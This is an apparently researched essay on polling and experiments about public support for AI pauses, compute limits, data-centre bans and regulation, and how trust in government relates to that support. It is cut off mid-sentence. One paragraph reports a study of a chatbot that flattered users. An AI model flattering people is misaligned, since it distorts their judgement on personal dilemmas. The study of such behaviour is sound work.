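Few polls ask directly about a legal cap on computing power. A pollster would first have to explain what training compute is, and few respondents would know whether 10²⁴ FLOP is a large amount.

The poll question closest to a compute limit comes from *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. In 2023, 64 per cent of respondents supported a global ban on data centres "large enough to train AI systems that are smarter than humans". This describes the purpose of a compute limit but doesn't set a number, which is the hard part. A real cap would also stop some projects that would have turned out to be harmless, and would need inspectors. People who support the purpose might not accept those consequences.

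Americans support restricting other countries' access to computing power. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 64% backed controls on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries, and 16% opposed them. But these controls are meant partly to keep the United States ahead, so someone could support them and still want American companies to build as fast as possible.

Opposition to data centres may be only indirect evidence of support for limiting compute. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that 61% of 1,320 US adult citizens surveyed from 16 June to 19 July opposed having one built near them. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) describes a poll by the consulting firm Milltown Partners in which nearly half of respondents supported a temporary ban on building data centres. Only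 a small fraction of the opponents lived near one, and Axios interprets their opposition partly as an expression of wider anger about AI.

The Annenberg survey gives a reason to doubt that reading. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in four months, while people's expectations of AI's effect on the country stayed the same. Something other than growing fear of AI must explain most of that rise, perhaps worries about power bills, water or noise. If one town refuses a data centre, the developer may also just build it in another, leaving total compute unchanged.

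### How the alternatives change the answer

The AI Policy Institute's survey also shows how far support for a strong measure can depend on what people compare it with. Most of its questions were forced choices between two stated options. The table shows six of these questions, with the more popular option first.

| Choice | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory guardrails, or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 14% |
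| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 19% |
| Mandatory guardrails, or a temporary ban | 66% to 21% | 13% |
| No local data centre, or one without AI rules | 57% to 21% | 22% |
| Local data centre with guardrails, or one without AI rules | 73% to 6% | 20% |
| Local data centre with guardrails, or none | 47% to 38% | 15% |

The temporary ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems more powerful than existing ones, until research proved the new systems would be safe. The guardrails option would require companies to adopt safety and security measures for their most advanced models, including protections against bioweapons and against AI evading human control. Support for the ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was guardrails.

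A fall in concern cannot plausibly explain this difference, because the same people answered both questions, with too little time in between to become much less afraid of AI. The detailed results from the AI Policy Institute (2026) give results for all 1,007 respondents on each question about the ban and on all three about data centres.

Sixty-three per cent chose the ban over no regulation, and 66% chose guardrails over the ban. Those shares add up to 129%, so at least 29% of the sample must have done both. Their order of preference was guardrails, then the ban, then no regulation. With the same preferences, they would appear to support a ban in a poll that compared it with no regulation and to oppose it in a poll that compared it with guardrails.

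They resemble the middle group of voters in the earlier example of the thermostatic response. If Congress made guardrails mandatory, support for a ban could fall a long way even if everyone stayed as worried as before.

Support for a ban would probably fall by less than the 42 points in the survey. In June 2026 some states already had AI laws and the government was testing some models by agreement with companies, so Americans were not starting from "no regulation". A real law might also look less effective than the one in the question. The guardrails option included preventing AI from evading human control, and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) notes that supporters of regulation consider this unsolved for the most important systems. Respondents could therefore choose the safety that a ban is supposed to provide without accepting the delay. If respondents had been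 told that guardrails might fail, more of them might have kept supporting the ban.

Support for a ban differed by education only when guardrails were available as an option. When the choice was between a ban and no regulation, 63% of people chose the ban, both among those with a college degree and among those without one. When guardrails were available, 13% of graduates still chose the ban, compared with 25% of non-graduates.

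Data centres followed a similar pattern, with support for keeping them out falling from 57% to 38% when the data centre came with guardrails. These guardrails included both safety rules and job protections such as retraining, so the result doesn't show which of them reduced opposition. Support for a data centre with guardrails was 47%, although the AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) describes this as "majority support".

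According to the same press release, large majorities of both parties would accept a local data centre with guardrails, but those majorities come from a question in which both options included a data centre. When people could refuse one, Democrats split evenly, 44% to 44%, while Republicans preferred the regulated data centre by 54% to 29%.

The institute wrote the questions itself, and the results fit what it already believed about public opinion. Its executive director, Daniel Colson, had told TIME after an earlier poll that people overwhelmingly wanted a "third path" between stopping AI and giving companies free rein. The respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, which are less reliable than random samples. In 2023 the polling company YouGov asked some of the institute's questions in the same words and got similar answers. This gives some reassurance about the panels,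 but it doesn't show whether the wording influenced the answers. The comparison between the two questions about a ban is more trustworthy than either percentage alone, since anything unusual about the sample would affect both.

Respondents can also contradict themselves when only the direction of a question changes. In the AIMS survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when the question was worded in terms of opposition. These add up to 108%, so at least some of the apparent support or opposition comes from people's tendency to agree with whatever statement they are given. Forced-choice questions reduce this problem because they have no statement to agree with.

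### Questions that state a cost

Some pollsters mention a possible drawback in their questions, usually slower progress. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed this. Gallup found similar support, with 80% in favour of keeping safety rules. Support was lower in Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*, where 62% of voters in March 2025 wanted strict rules even if they slowed innovation and 20% wanted fewer rules even if AI became riskier. Change Research may have found less support because it asked about "strict" rules, while Gallup asked only about maintaining rules.

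Falling behind China is a harder test of support for stricter rules than slower development, because 65% of voters in the same Change Research survey thought preserving the American lead was a worthwhile goal. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a later Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters, conducted from 3 to 7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if that might mean losing the American lead to China. Republicans were less enthusiastic than other voters, but more supported stricter rules than opposed them.

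However, people may not be very worried about losing to China. In Verasight's June 2026 survey, 25% were very concerned about the United States falling behind China and 35% were not concerned at all, while 46% were very concerned about AI systems that humans could no longer control or shut down. If someone cares little about the race with China, their willingness to lose it is weak evidence of what else they would give up.

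Pollsters can increase support for fast AI development by dwelling on the drawbacks of slowing down. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, the share who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%, after respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Two-thirds still did not choose that answer, but they had spent only a few minutes on the subject. A real proposal for a pause would face months of campaigning by companies and politicians who oppose it.

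The pollsters didn't ask people to give up anything of their own in any of these questions. In Bryson Gillette's survey for the Future of Life Institute, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI that performs as well as human experts, and 64% supported an immediate pause, so at least 47% must have held both views. They might be willing to wait longer for cures in exchange for safety, or they might not have noticed that a pause could delay cures.

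Support for a pause is also weaker than it appears from the headline figures. If half of the people who "somewhat" favoured the pause in Verasight's poll changed their minds after learning its drawbacks, support would fall from 67% to about 51%.

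## Trust in government and support for slowing AI

Most proposals for a pause, a licensing scheme or a compute limit would put a national government in charge. People who trust their government to regulate AI may therefore be more willing to let it slow development. Or they may assume that officials have AI under control, and so worry less and see less need for a slowdown.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

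*Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries. In the median country, 55% of adults had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively. The share ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India. Trust in the two leading AI powers was lower. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) gives medians of 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. This lower trust would be a disadvantage for a pause led by the United States and China, as in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted.

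According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review of data on AI, 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. The review also includes a 2025 survey by the polling company Ipsos, which asked people in 30 countries whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Only 31% of Americans did, the lowest share of any country. The average was 54%, and Singapore had the highest share, at 81%.

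Ipsos also found less trust than Pew in India (65% against 89%) and in Germany, the Netherlands and Australia, where Pew's figures were about two-thirds or more and Ipsos's were between 46% and 49%. Pew asked about effective regulation and Ipsos about responsible regulation, so some people may think officials can regulate AI but doubt they would do it responsibly. However, Pew also asked about people's "country" rather than their government, and the two organisations used different samples, so this is only weak evidence that people judge officials' competence separately from their motives.

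In 19 of the 25 countries Pew surveyed, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it. In Greece the gap was 35 percentage points. The people who trust regulators most therefore tend to have the least reason to want a slowdown. Trusting regulators may have made them less worried about AI, or they may just be optimistic about both AI and officials.

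Trust also depends on who is in office. In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party trusted the government more than other people did. According to Pew data reported by IT-Online, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats in the United States trusted the government to regulate AI effectively in 2025, when Donald Trump was president.

Trust in the administration may lower demand for AI regulation in general while raising support for specific measures. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65% of Americans surveyed in February and March 2026 said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. The share was 77% among Democrats and 53% among Republicans. Yet in the AI Policy Institute's survey that June, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support safety tests by the federal government. People who trust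 the administration may be more satisfied with its record and also more willing to give it new powers.

Opinions differed more by expectations about AI than by political party. In the Annenberg survey, 83% of those who expected AI to have a very negative impact said the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive impact.

Americans don't agree on which institution should oversee AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports on a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters from December 2025. Twenty-eight per cent wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In total, 61% chose some part of government, but the industry was more popular than any single part. Women and voters under 30 were more likely than men and older voters to favour a slower pace, but they also leaned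 towards letting the industry monitor itself, so people can evidently want a slowdown without having much faith in government.

People's answers depend on the options offered. When the Annenberg researchers asked only whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government, while Congress and the president together got 35% in the Fox News poll. In Sargent and colleagues' survey, the respondents who favoured partnerships did so despite rating American dominance in AI as very important. Some Americans might therefore accept shared control of a slowdown more readily than control by the federal government alone.

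### Whether laws would make people more comfortable with AI

In the UK, 72% of people say laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in an earlier survey, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). The institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, surveyed 3,513 people with the Alan Turing Institute. NatCen, a British social research organisation, found that this view was common across the political spectrum.

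These respondents may have been asking for rules. Greenberg, in *UK Public Wants More Regulation to Feel Okay About AI*, reports that 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. More than 75% wanted the government or independent regulators, not private companies alone, to oversee AI safety. Concern had also grown since the first survey about all six uses of AI covered in both surveys. The rise from 62% to 72% could therefore mean that more people were worried and wanted protection.

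Taken literally, though, the answer is a prediction that a law would make people less uneasy, which is close to the reassurance effect. Nuala Polo, who leads the Ada Lovelace Institute's UK policy work, told TechRound that people are less likely to adopt new technologies when they don't trust government policy to protect them. If she is right, a good law would encourage people to use AI, and people who are comfortable using it have less reason to want a slowdown.

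Both readings could be true of the same person, who might demand a law now and lose interest in further measures once it passed. But the question was hypothetical, and people may not know how they would feel about a law that nobody has described to them. The full survey, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), also covered eight specific uses of AI, such as facial recognition in policing. A law could make someone more comfortable with police use of facial recognition without changing their fear of superhuman AI.

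### How trust relates to support for a slowdown

Bullock and colleagues measured trust, perceived risk and support for slowing AI in the same people. They used answers from 1,099 US adults recruited through online survey panels between May and July 2023 to match the population in traits such as age, education and region.

Bullock and colleagues measured support for a slowdown by averaging three answers, each on a seven-point scale. Respondents said how far they agreed that they supported public campaigns to slow AI development, supported government regulation that slows it, and opposed such regulation. The researchers reversed the last answer before averaging. They measured support for bans similarly, with items on AI smarter than humans, the data centres needed to train it, and sentient AI.

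Their index of trust in government also has three items:

- how much people trust governments, which the question describes as one of the parts of AI systems
- whether people agree that governments have the power to enforce regulations on AI development effectively
- whether people think governments have the power to regulate AI development at all

Only the first item is about trust. The other two are about power and effectiveness, so the index mostly measures perceived competence. This matters because many people evidently thought governments could regulate AI but did not trust them much. On the seven-point scale, trust in governments averaged 3.1, while their perceived power to enforce regulations averaged 4.8.

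Two more indexes measured trust in AI companies and trust in AI systems such as chatbots and robots. For perceived risk, respondents said how much they agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction and that it might harm them personally, people in the United States or future generations.

Bullock and colleagues then fitted regressions in three steps. They started with personal traits and exposure to AI, which explained 8% of the variation in support for a slowdown. Adding the three kinds of trust raised this to 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

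The table gives results for slowdown support in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out people's answers are. The first column shows the raw correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and does not adjust for other differences between people. The other columns show how much higher or lower support is among people who score one SD higher on that row's measure but are alike on everything else in the model.

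| Measure | Raw correlation | Model without perceived risk | Model with perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government (index) | −0.05 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.41 | −0.27 | −0.14 |
| Trust in AI | −0.46 | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| Perceived risk | 0.60 | not included | 0.49 |

Trust in government has almost no raw correlation with slowdown support, yet it predicts more support in both models. The reason is that people who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies and AI itself. Someone one SD higher on the government index is on average 0.50 SD higher in trust in companies and 0.39 SD higher in trust in AI, and both go with less support for a slowdown. Adding everything up gives

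0.23 + 0.50 × (−0.27) + 0.39 × (−0.37) ≈ −0.05

which matches the raw correlation. The sum leaves out personal traits such as age, but these make little difference.

The item that measures only trust in governments has a much weaker link to support. When Bullock and colleagues replaced the index with it, the coefficient fell from 0.23 to 0.09 in the model without perceived risk and from 0.16 to 0.08 in the model with it. The item's raw correlation with support for a slowdown is −0.28. The difference suggests that believing a government can enforce rules matters more for supporting a slowdown than trusting it.

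If the coefficients reflect cause and effect, support for a slowdown also depends on the kind of government action. Ordering a company to withdraw an unsafe model could make officials look capable and the company look careless, which should increase support. An official safety certificate could raise trust in the government, the company and the model, so by the sum above, its effect on support could be close to zero.

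### How much reassurance would cancel a gain in trust

The model with perceived risk provides rough real values for the weights in the earlier two-path formula. Each SD of trust in government goes with 0.16 SD more support for a slowdown, and each SD of perceived risk with 0.49 SD more. Suppose a government action raises trust and lowers perceived risk. The two effects cancel when

0.16 × rise in trust = 0.49 × fall in perceived risk

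so the break-even fall in perceived risk is 0.16/0.49, or about 0.33, of the rise in trust. Support for a slowdown drops if the action lowers perceived risk by more than about a third as much as it raises trust, with both measured in SDs. For bans, the coefficients are 0.12 and 0.59, so a fall in risk of only about a fifth of the gain in trust is enough.

For example, an enforcement order that raised the trust index by 0.3 SD, or about half a point on the seven-point scale, would add about 0.05 SD to slowdown support, or less than a tenth of a point on its seven-point scale. A fall in perceived risk of 0.1 SD, or about a sixth of a point, would cancel that gain.

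This calculation assumes that trust in companies and in AI stays the same. If the order also raised each by 0.1 SD, it would add only about 0.016 SD to support before any change in perceived risk. A fall in perceived risk of about 0.03 SD, a ninth of the gain in trust in government, would then cancel that increase.

The data provide some evidence against a large reassurance effect. The coefficient for trust in government is 0.23 without perceived risk in the model and 0.16 with it. Since perceived risk has a coefficient of 0.49, the difference of 0.07 implies that people one SD higher on the government index see about 0.14 SD more risk than others with the same trust in companies and in AI. If faith in the government's ability to regulate AI reassured people, they should see less risk.

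However, comparing people who trust AI equally may hide the reassurance. If people trust chatbots because they think the government regulates them, holding trust in AI constant removes part of the reassuring effect. Without any adjustment, people who score higher on the government index see slightly less risk, with a correlation of −0.12.

### Why these correlations don't establish cause

The best estimate of the effect of trust in government depends on why people who trust the government also trust AI. If some people are more trusting in general, the estimate adjusted for trust in AI, 0.23, is better. If trusting the government leads people to trust AI and AI companies, the adjustment removes part of the effect, and the raw correlation of −0.05 may be closer to the truth. Bullock and colleagues asked everything in a single survey, so their data cannot show which explanation is correct.

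People's views on slowing AI could also influence their trust in government. Those who want a slowdown have a reason to believe governments can deliver one, since otherwise asking for it would be pointless. Opponents of regulation may likewise prefer to think it can't work.

The risk coefficient may be too high. Respondents rated both the risk items and the slowdown items by how much they agreed with them, so a tendency to agree with any statement would make the two measures look more closely related than they are. The reversed item on opposing regulation offsets some of this. If the true risk coefficient were 0.30 instead of 0.49 and the trust coefficient stayed at 0.16, support would drop only if perceived risk fell by more than about half as much as trust rose. The break-even figure of a third is therefore rough even if the relationships are causal.

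The coefficients also measure differences between people, while the question here is how the same people change after seeing the government act. Someone who has always thought officials competent may differ in many ways from someone who changed their mind last week because a regulator blocked a model. Bullock and colleagues say they could not test cause and effect with their data, and call for experiments and repeated surveys.

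### A survey of seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear link between trust in government and support for regulation among their 14,239 respondents. The survey company Dynata recruited at least 2,000 people in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents used seven-point scales to rate how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation" and how much confidence they had in their national government.

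Lundgren and Tallberg compared people within each country and adjusted for perceived risk, trust in technology firms, and traits such as age, education and income. People with high trust in government scored 0.12 points higher on support for regulation than people with low trust. The standard error was 0.079, giving a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.28 points, which is compatible with either no relationship or a small positive one.

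The raw correlation between trust in government and support for regulation was 0.06. People who trusted their government tended to see less risk in AI (−0.26) and to trust technology firms more (0.44). Both patterns resemble those in the 2023 American data.

Trust in government may matter more for people's views on who should regulate AI. In the conjoint experiment, respondents with more confidence in their government more strongly preferred rules written by government authorities to rules written by technology firms. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this comparison and treat it as exploratory. The result fits the polls about who should be in charge, because people who want AI regulated can still disagree about who should do it.

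Preferences for government rules also varied by country. Chinese respondents chose them about 10 percentage points more often than rules written by firms, and Americans about 3 points more often. Brazilians slightly preferred the firms' rules. Respondents preferred government rules for AI in policing and warfare but had no clear preference for AI in the workplace.

Across all seven countries, a proposal's aim made a bigger difference than who wrote the rules. A safety aim raised the chance that respondents would choose a proposal by 22 percentage points in the United Kingdom, 21 in Germany and 17 in the United States. The effects in India (3 points) and China (1 point) were not statistically significant. The experiment did not vary trust, so it cannot show how greater trust would affect support.

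### Why the two surveys differ

The surveys asked about different outcomes, and people can agree that AI requires regulation but still oppose a slowdown. The other results suggest that the two questions measure different attitudes. Perceived risk correlated at 0.60 with support for a slowdown in Bullock and colleagues' data, but at only 0.11 with support for regulation in Lundgren and Tallberg's. Trust in companies predicted less support for a slowdown, while people with high trust in technology firms were, if anything, slightly more likely to agree that AI requires regulation.

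The wording of the items may also play a role. Two of the three slowdown items mention "government regulation", whereas "AI requires regulation" mentions no regulator, so respondents who distrust the government might reject the former and accept the latter. But this is unlikely to be the main reason, because the items on bans do not mention the government either, and Bullock and colleagues' index predicted support for bans almost as well as support for a slowdown (0.20 and 0.23 without perceived risk).

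The surveys also measured trust differently. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about confidence in the national government, without mentioning AI or the power to enforce rules, so their result is more fairly compared with Bullock and colleagues' single item. That item's coefficient was 0.08 with perceived risk in the model. If high-trust and low-trust people differed by about two SDs in trust, it would predict a gap of about 0.16 SD in their support. Lundgren and Tallberg's interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.17 SD, which just includes that figure. Much of the apparent disagreement disappears when both surveys use a plain measure of trust.

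Careless answers may have weakened the correlations in the seven-country survey, since random answers would pull them towards zero. About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, which told them to ignore a question about news sources and select only radio and TikTok. Some of them may still have read the other questions properly.

The choice of countries may also matter. A positive relationship in one country could cancel out a negative one in another, and Lundgren and Tallberg do not report the trust result for each country. Comparing country averages gives a different result. The table combines Lundgren and Tallberg's averages with the Ipsos figures for the six countries in both surveys.

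| Country | Trust government to regulate AI responsibly | Average agreement that AI requires regulation (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 31% | 5.40 |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 5.54 |
| Brazil | 48% | 5.28 |
| Germany | 49% | 5.30 |
| South Africa | 55% | 5.07 |
| India | 65% | 4.77 |

Countries with more trust in government tend to show less agreement, with a correlation of about −0.9 across the six. Trust may reassure people, but six countries is a small sample, and they differ in many other ways. For example, the Indian and South African samples were younger, and younger people agreed less in the survey as a whole. Inattention may also have lowered the Indian average, since more than half of respondents there failed the attention check and random answers would pull the average towards 4. South Africans passed the check more often than anyone else, so inattention is unlikely to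 explain their low score.

Finally, the Americans who trusted the government in 2025 may not have been the same people who trusted it in 2023. Joe Biden was president during Bullock and colleagues' survey, and Trump was president by the time of the seven-country survey. If Americans tend to trust a government run by their own party, Democrats were probably overrepresented among trusting Americans in 2023, and Republicans in 2025. Republicans were also less likely than Democrats to tell the Annenberg researchers in 2026 that the government had done too little. The link between trust and support for regulation could therefore weaken or reverse after an election even if nobody changed their mind about AI. Repeating Bullock and colleagues' questions under the current administration, with party added to the model, would test this.

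## Experiments on attitudes to AI regulation

No published experiment appears to have told people about an AI law, an enforcement order or a regulator's failure and then asked whether they support slowing AI development. Researchers have tested parts of the process, though, by changing how dangerous people thought AI was or how much they trusted the government, or by telling them that an outside body had approved an AI product. These studies were randomised, so unlike the surveys of trust, they can show cause and effect.

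### News about AI's dangers and benefits

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested whether news about AI's environmental effects changes support for regulating it. Their 2,142 US participants read a short text about how AI can save energy, one about how much energy it uses, or nothing. Each text came from either a scientist or a news outlet. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment and their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, both on scales from −100 to 100.

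| Rating | Average without a text | Change after positive text | Change after negative text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for regulation | 41.7 | −4.2 | +5.4 |

Brodeur and colleagues conclude that positive texts lowered support for regulation, but the evidence is weak. If the texts had no effect, chance would produce a fall at least this large about 7% of the time, which misses the usual 5% threshold. Only the version from a news outlet met that threshold, with a fall of 6.0 points. The evidence for the negative texts is stronger, with an equivalent probability of 2.7%, although a test for a change in either direction would roughly double that figure.

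Support for regulation moved only about a fifth as far as beliefs about the environment, in both directions. People who learn that AI is less harmful than they thought may become slightly less interested in regulating it. But these texts reassured people about the technology itself, whereas someone who feels safer because of a law has a reason to keep that law, even if they no longer want another one.

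The texts had more effect on a policy that closely matched their content. After reading about AI that saves energy in buildings, people rated subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling 15.4 points higher. News that a regulator had acted on one danger, such as fraud, might therefore have little effect on support for a pause intended to prevent a different danger.

Every version of the text also made people feel less informed about AI and the environment, by about 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. According to Shepherd and Kay, people who feel uninformed depend more on the government. But support for regulation rose after one kind of text and seemed to fall after the other, so feeling uninformed cannot explain both changes.

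Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found no consistent sign that news about AI's threat to humanity distracts people from its present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, participants saw five headlines about AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. In the first and third experiments, the headlines about a threat to humanity raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. Participants remained more worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The second experiment also measured support for AI governance, but the article's main text gives results only for perceived risks and benefits.

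The kind of danger in the news may matter as well. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had 1,063 Americans compare 18 messages about AI risks in October 2025. On each of 15 screens, people picked the most and the least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst. The researchers therefore argue that campaigners should concentrate on everyday harms.

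However, a message could come top without changing anyone's opinion, because one of the 18 would have come top even if none had any effect. Trippenbach and colleagues also found in focus groups that people who worried about their jobs rarely connected this worry with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A regulator that acted to protect jobs might get a lot of attention without increasing support for a pause.

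### Trust in a government that uses AI

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) found that people trusted the government more after reading that AI had made public services more efficient. The study recruited 1,198 people in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person read three short scenarios, about tax, welfare benefits and bail. In some versions, officials did all the work. In others, AI did the routine parts and brought clear benefits. Some of these AI versions also described a risk that the government would come to depend on AI, that people could not effectively challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

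When the scenario mentioned only benefits, average trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71 (0.36 SD), but people also felt that they and their country had less control over important decisions (0.25 SD). When the scenario mentioned both benefits and a risk, the risk outweighed the benefits. Trust fell below its level in the version with human officials, and the sense of lost control rose by 0.84 to 0.89 SD.

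Wuttke and colleagues measure trust by averaging responses to two statements. One is about the government's motives (that it always acts in its citizens' best interests) and the other is about its competence (that it makes quick and good decisions). A story about efficiency seems more likely to change responses to the second, but the average doesn't show which one changed.

The experiment also found what looks like a thermostatic response. Participants said whether the state should use more AI, less AI or the current amount. Among those who read the version with human officials, 45% wanted more, compared with 23% of those who read about AI that worked well, even though the latter version increased trust in the government. Many probably felt the government in the scenario already used enough AI, although the sense of lost control may have put some people off.

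The experiment did not involve regulation, and a government that uses AI well in its tax office may still be unable to judge whether a new model is safe. But the experiment shows that one short text can noticeably change trust in government, at least for a few minutes. It also suggests that researchers should ask about trust and control separately, because people might trust a capable AI regulator more and yet feel they have less control over decisions about AI.

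### Trust labels and regulatory approval

Labels and certificates tell people that someone has checked an AI system, so experiments on them come closer to regulation. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed 340 US patients 16 pairs of labels for an AI smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. The labels varied in eight kinds of information, including whether they mentioned a regulator's approval. Mentioning approval made patients 19 percentage points more likely to trust a device more than its rival, the largest effect of the eight. It made them 13 points more likely to choose to use the device, compared with 18 points for mentioning that a doctor checked the results.

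This experiment comes closest to varying what a regulator does, but the 19-point rise in trust probably overstates how much approval would reassure the public. The patients compared two labels side by side, and some may have assumed that a device without the line about approval had failed to get it. They were volunteers from a health research registry, and more than three-quarters had a university degree. Approval raised trust by 25 points among patients who were good at reading health information and by 14 points among the rest.

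Medicine may be an unusually favourable case too. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025), 1,491 US adults read about advances in language, medicine and dating that either did or did not involve AI. People trusted the AI advances less, but the gap was smallest in medicine and largest in dating.

Outside medicine, certificates have had less consistent effects. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people and concluded that labels can effectively communicate that an AI system is trustworthy. But Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, found almost no effect on trust. They asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through one of four advisers: an AI with no certificate, an AI that a reliable agency had certified as unbiased, an AI with a mathematical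 proof that it would respect their preferences, or a certified human. With about 130 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than a third of a standard deviation.

Tausch and colleagues then told participants whether the investment had succeeded or failed, and this changed their trust much more than the certificate had. If voters judge regulators in the same way, hearing that an agency had caught or missed a dangerous fault should affect how competent they think it is more than hearing that it exists, provided that such news reaches them.

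The effect of a certificate also seems to depend on who issues it. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, but trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people, most of whom used or developed AI at work, for *Bridging the Communication Gap*, and similarly found that the credibility of the labelling authority was one of the main influences on their trust.

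The reassurance effect should therefore be strongest among people who already trust the regulator. In Greece or the United States, where few people have that trust, an official certificate might reassure hardly anyone. But none of these studies tested whether people who felt reassured wanted less regulation.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Explicit warnings lowered their trust in its performance by 0.11 SD and their moral trust in it by 0.16 to 0.18 SD, but did little to reduce the influence of its advice. Similarly, people who read about a blocked model might say that AI is more dangerous without changing their answer about a pause.

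### The missing experiment

The studies closest to the missing experiment concern the rules people would like. *Designing for trust*, by Leidorf-Tidå and König, uses a conjoint experiment to study support for different ways of regulating AI. *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, by Zou, Zufall and colleagues (2026), compares public opinion with the approach of the EU's AI law. Neither these studies nor Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment tests how people react to action a government has already taken.

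Many people could take part in such a test without already knowing about the action. The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act* describes a survey of 1,001 people by the polling company Forsa. The survey also found that 68% had little or no confidence in government policy to control AI's risks. Researchers could tell a random half of such a sample about the AI Act, then ask everyone about a pause. This would be cheap and realistic, but it would not show whether any effect came from people's views of the danger or of the regulator.

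A fuller experiment would vary government action and the regulator's competence separately. Four groups would read a short news report about a new AI model that outside researchers say could help criminals plan cyberattacks, a claim its developer denies. In half of the reports a regulator blocks the release, and in the other half it has not yet decided. Within each half, some reports would add that an independent audit found the regulator had caught nearly all the serious faults in earlier models, and an equal number that it had missed most of them. A fifth group would read unrelated news, to test whether reading about AI and its regulator changes opinion at all.

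All four reports should describe the suspected fault in the same words. Otherwise, people who read that the regulator had blocked the model would also learn of a danger that the others had not heard about. Because the developer denies the fault, people can still take the agency's decision as a sign that the researchers are right about the danger. The comparison report should say that the agency has not decided, because official permission to release the model would itself be a visible action and could reassure people.

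After reading, participants would answer questions on:

- how likely AI is to cause serious harm in the next ten years
- how able the agency is to find dangerous models and enforce its rules, with separate questions about its honesty and whose side it is on
- whether they support a pause, licensing and a compute limit, each with a stated cost and no condition that a new law could satisfy
- which they would choose from the existing rules, compulsory tests, licensing and a pause

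Half of the participants should answer the policy questions first, since thinking about danger could itself change their answers. The researchers should repeat the policy questions a few weeks later to see whether any effect lasts.

The audit would provide the kind of experiment Bullock and colleagues called for, because it would randomise who reads about a competent agency. News of a failing agency could raise or lower support for a slowdown, and its effect might differ between measures. Licensing relies on officials' judgement of each model, so a poor record should reduce support for licensing more than support for a pause.

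Randomising the audit would not fully separate the effect of perceived competence from that of perceived danger, because the audit could change both. Researchers could estimate how much of the effect is due to each, but people who become more worried may differ in other ways from people who don't. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges the same problem in its experiments on how close a risk feels. It would help to also randomise whether the report describes the suspected fault as minor or severe, so that the described danger varies randomly too.

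American participants might react to the president rather than to the agency. The report should therefore not name a president, and the researchers should randomise separately among Democrats, Republicans and independents. They should also tell participants afterwards that the story was invented, as Wuttke and colleagues did with their scenarios.

### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose 65% of people support a measure and the researchers want to detect a change of 3 percentage points. They use the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. The number of people needed in each of two groups is

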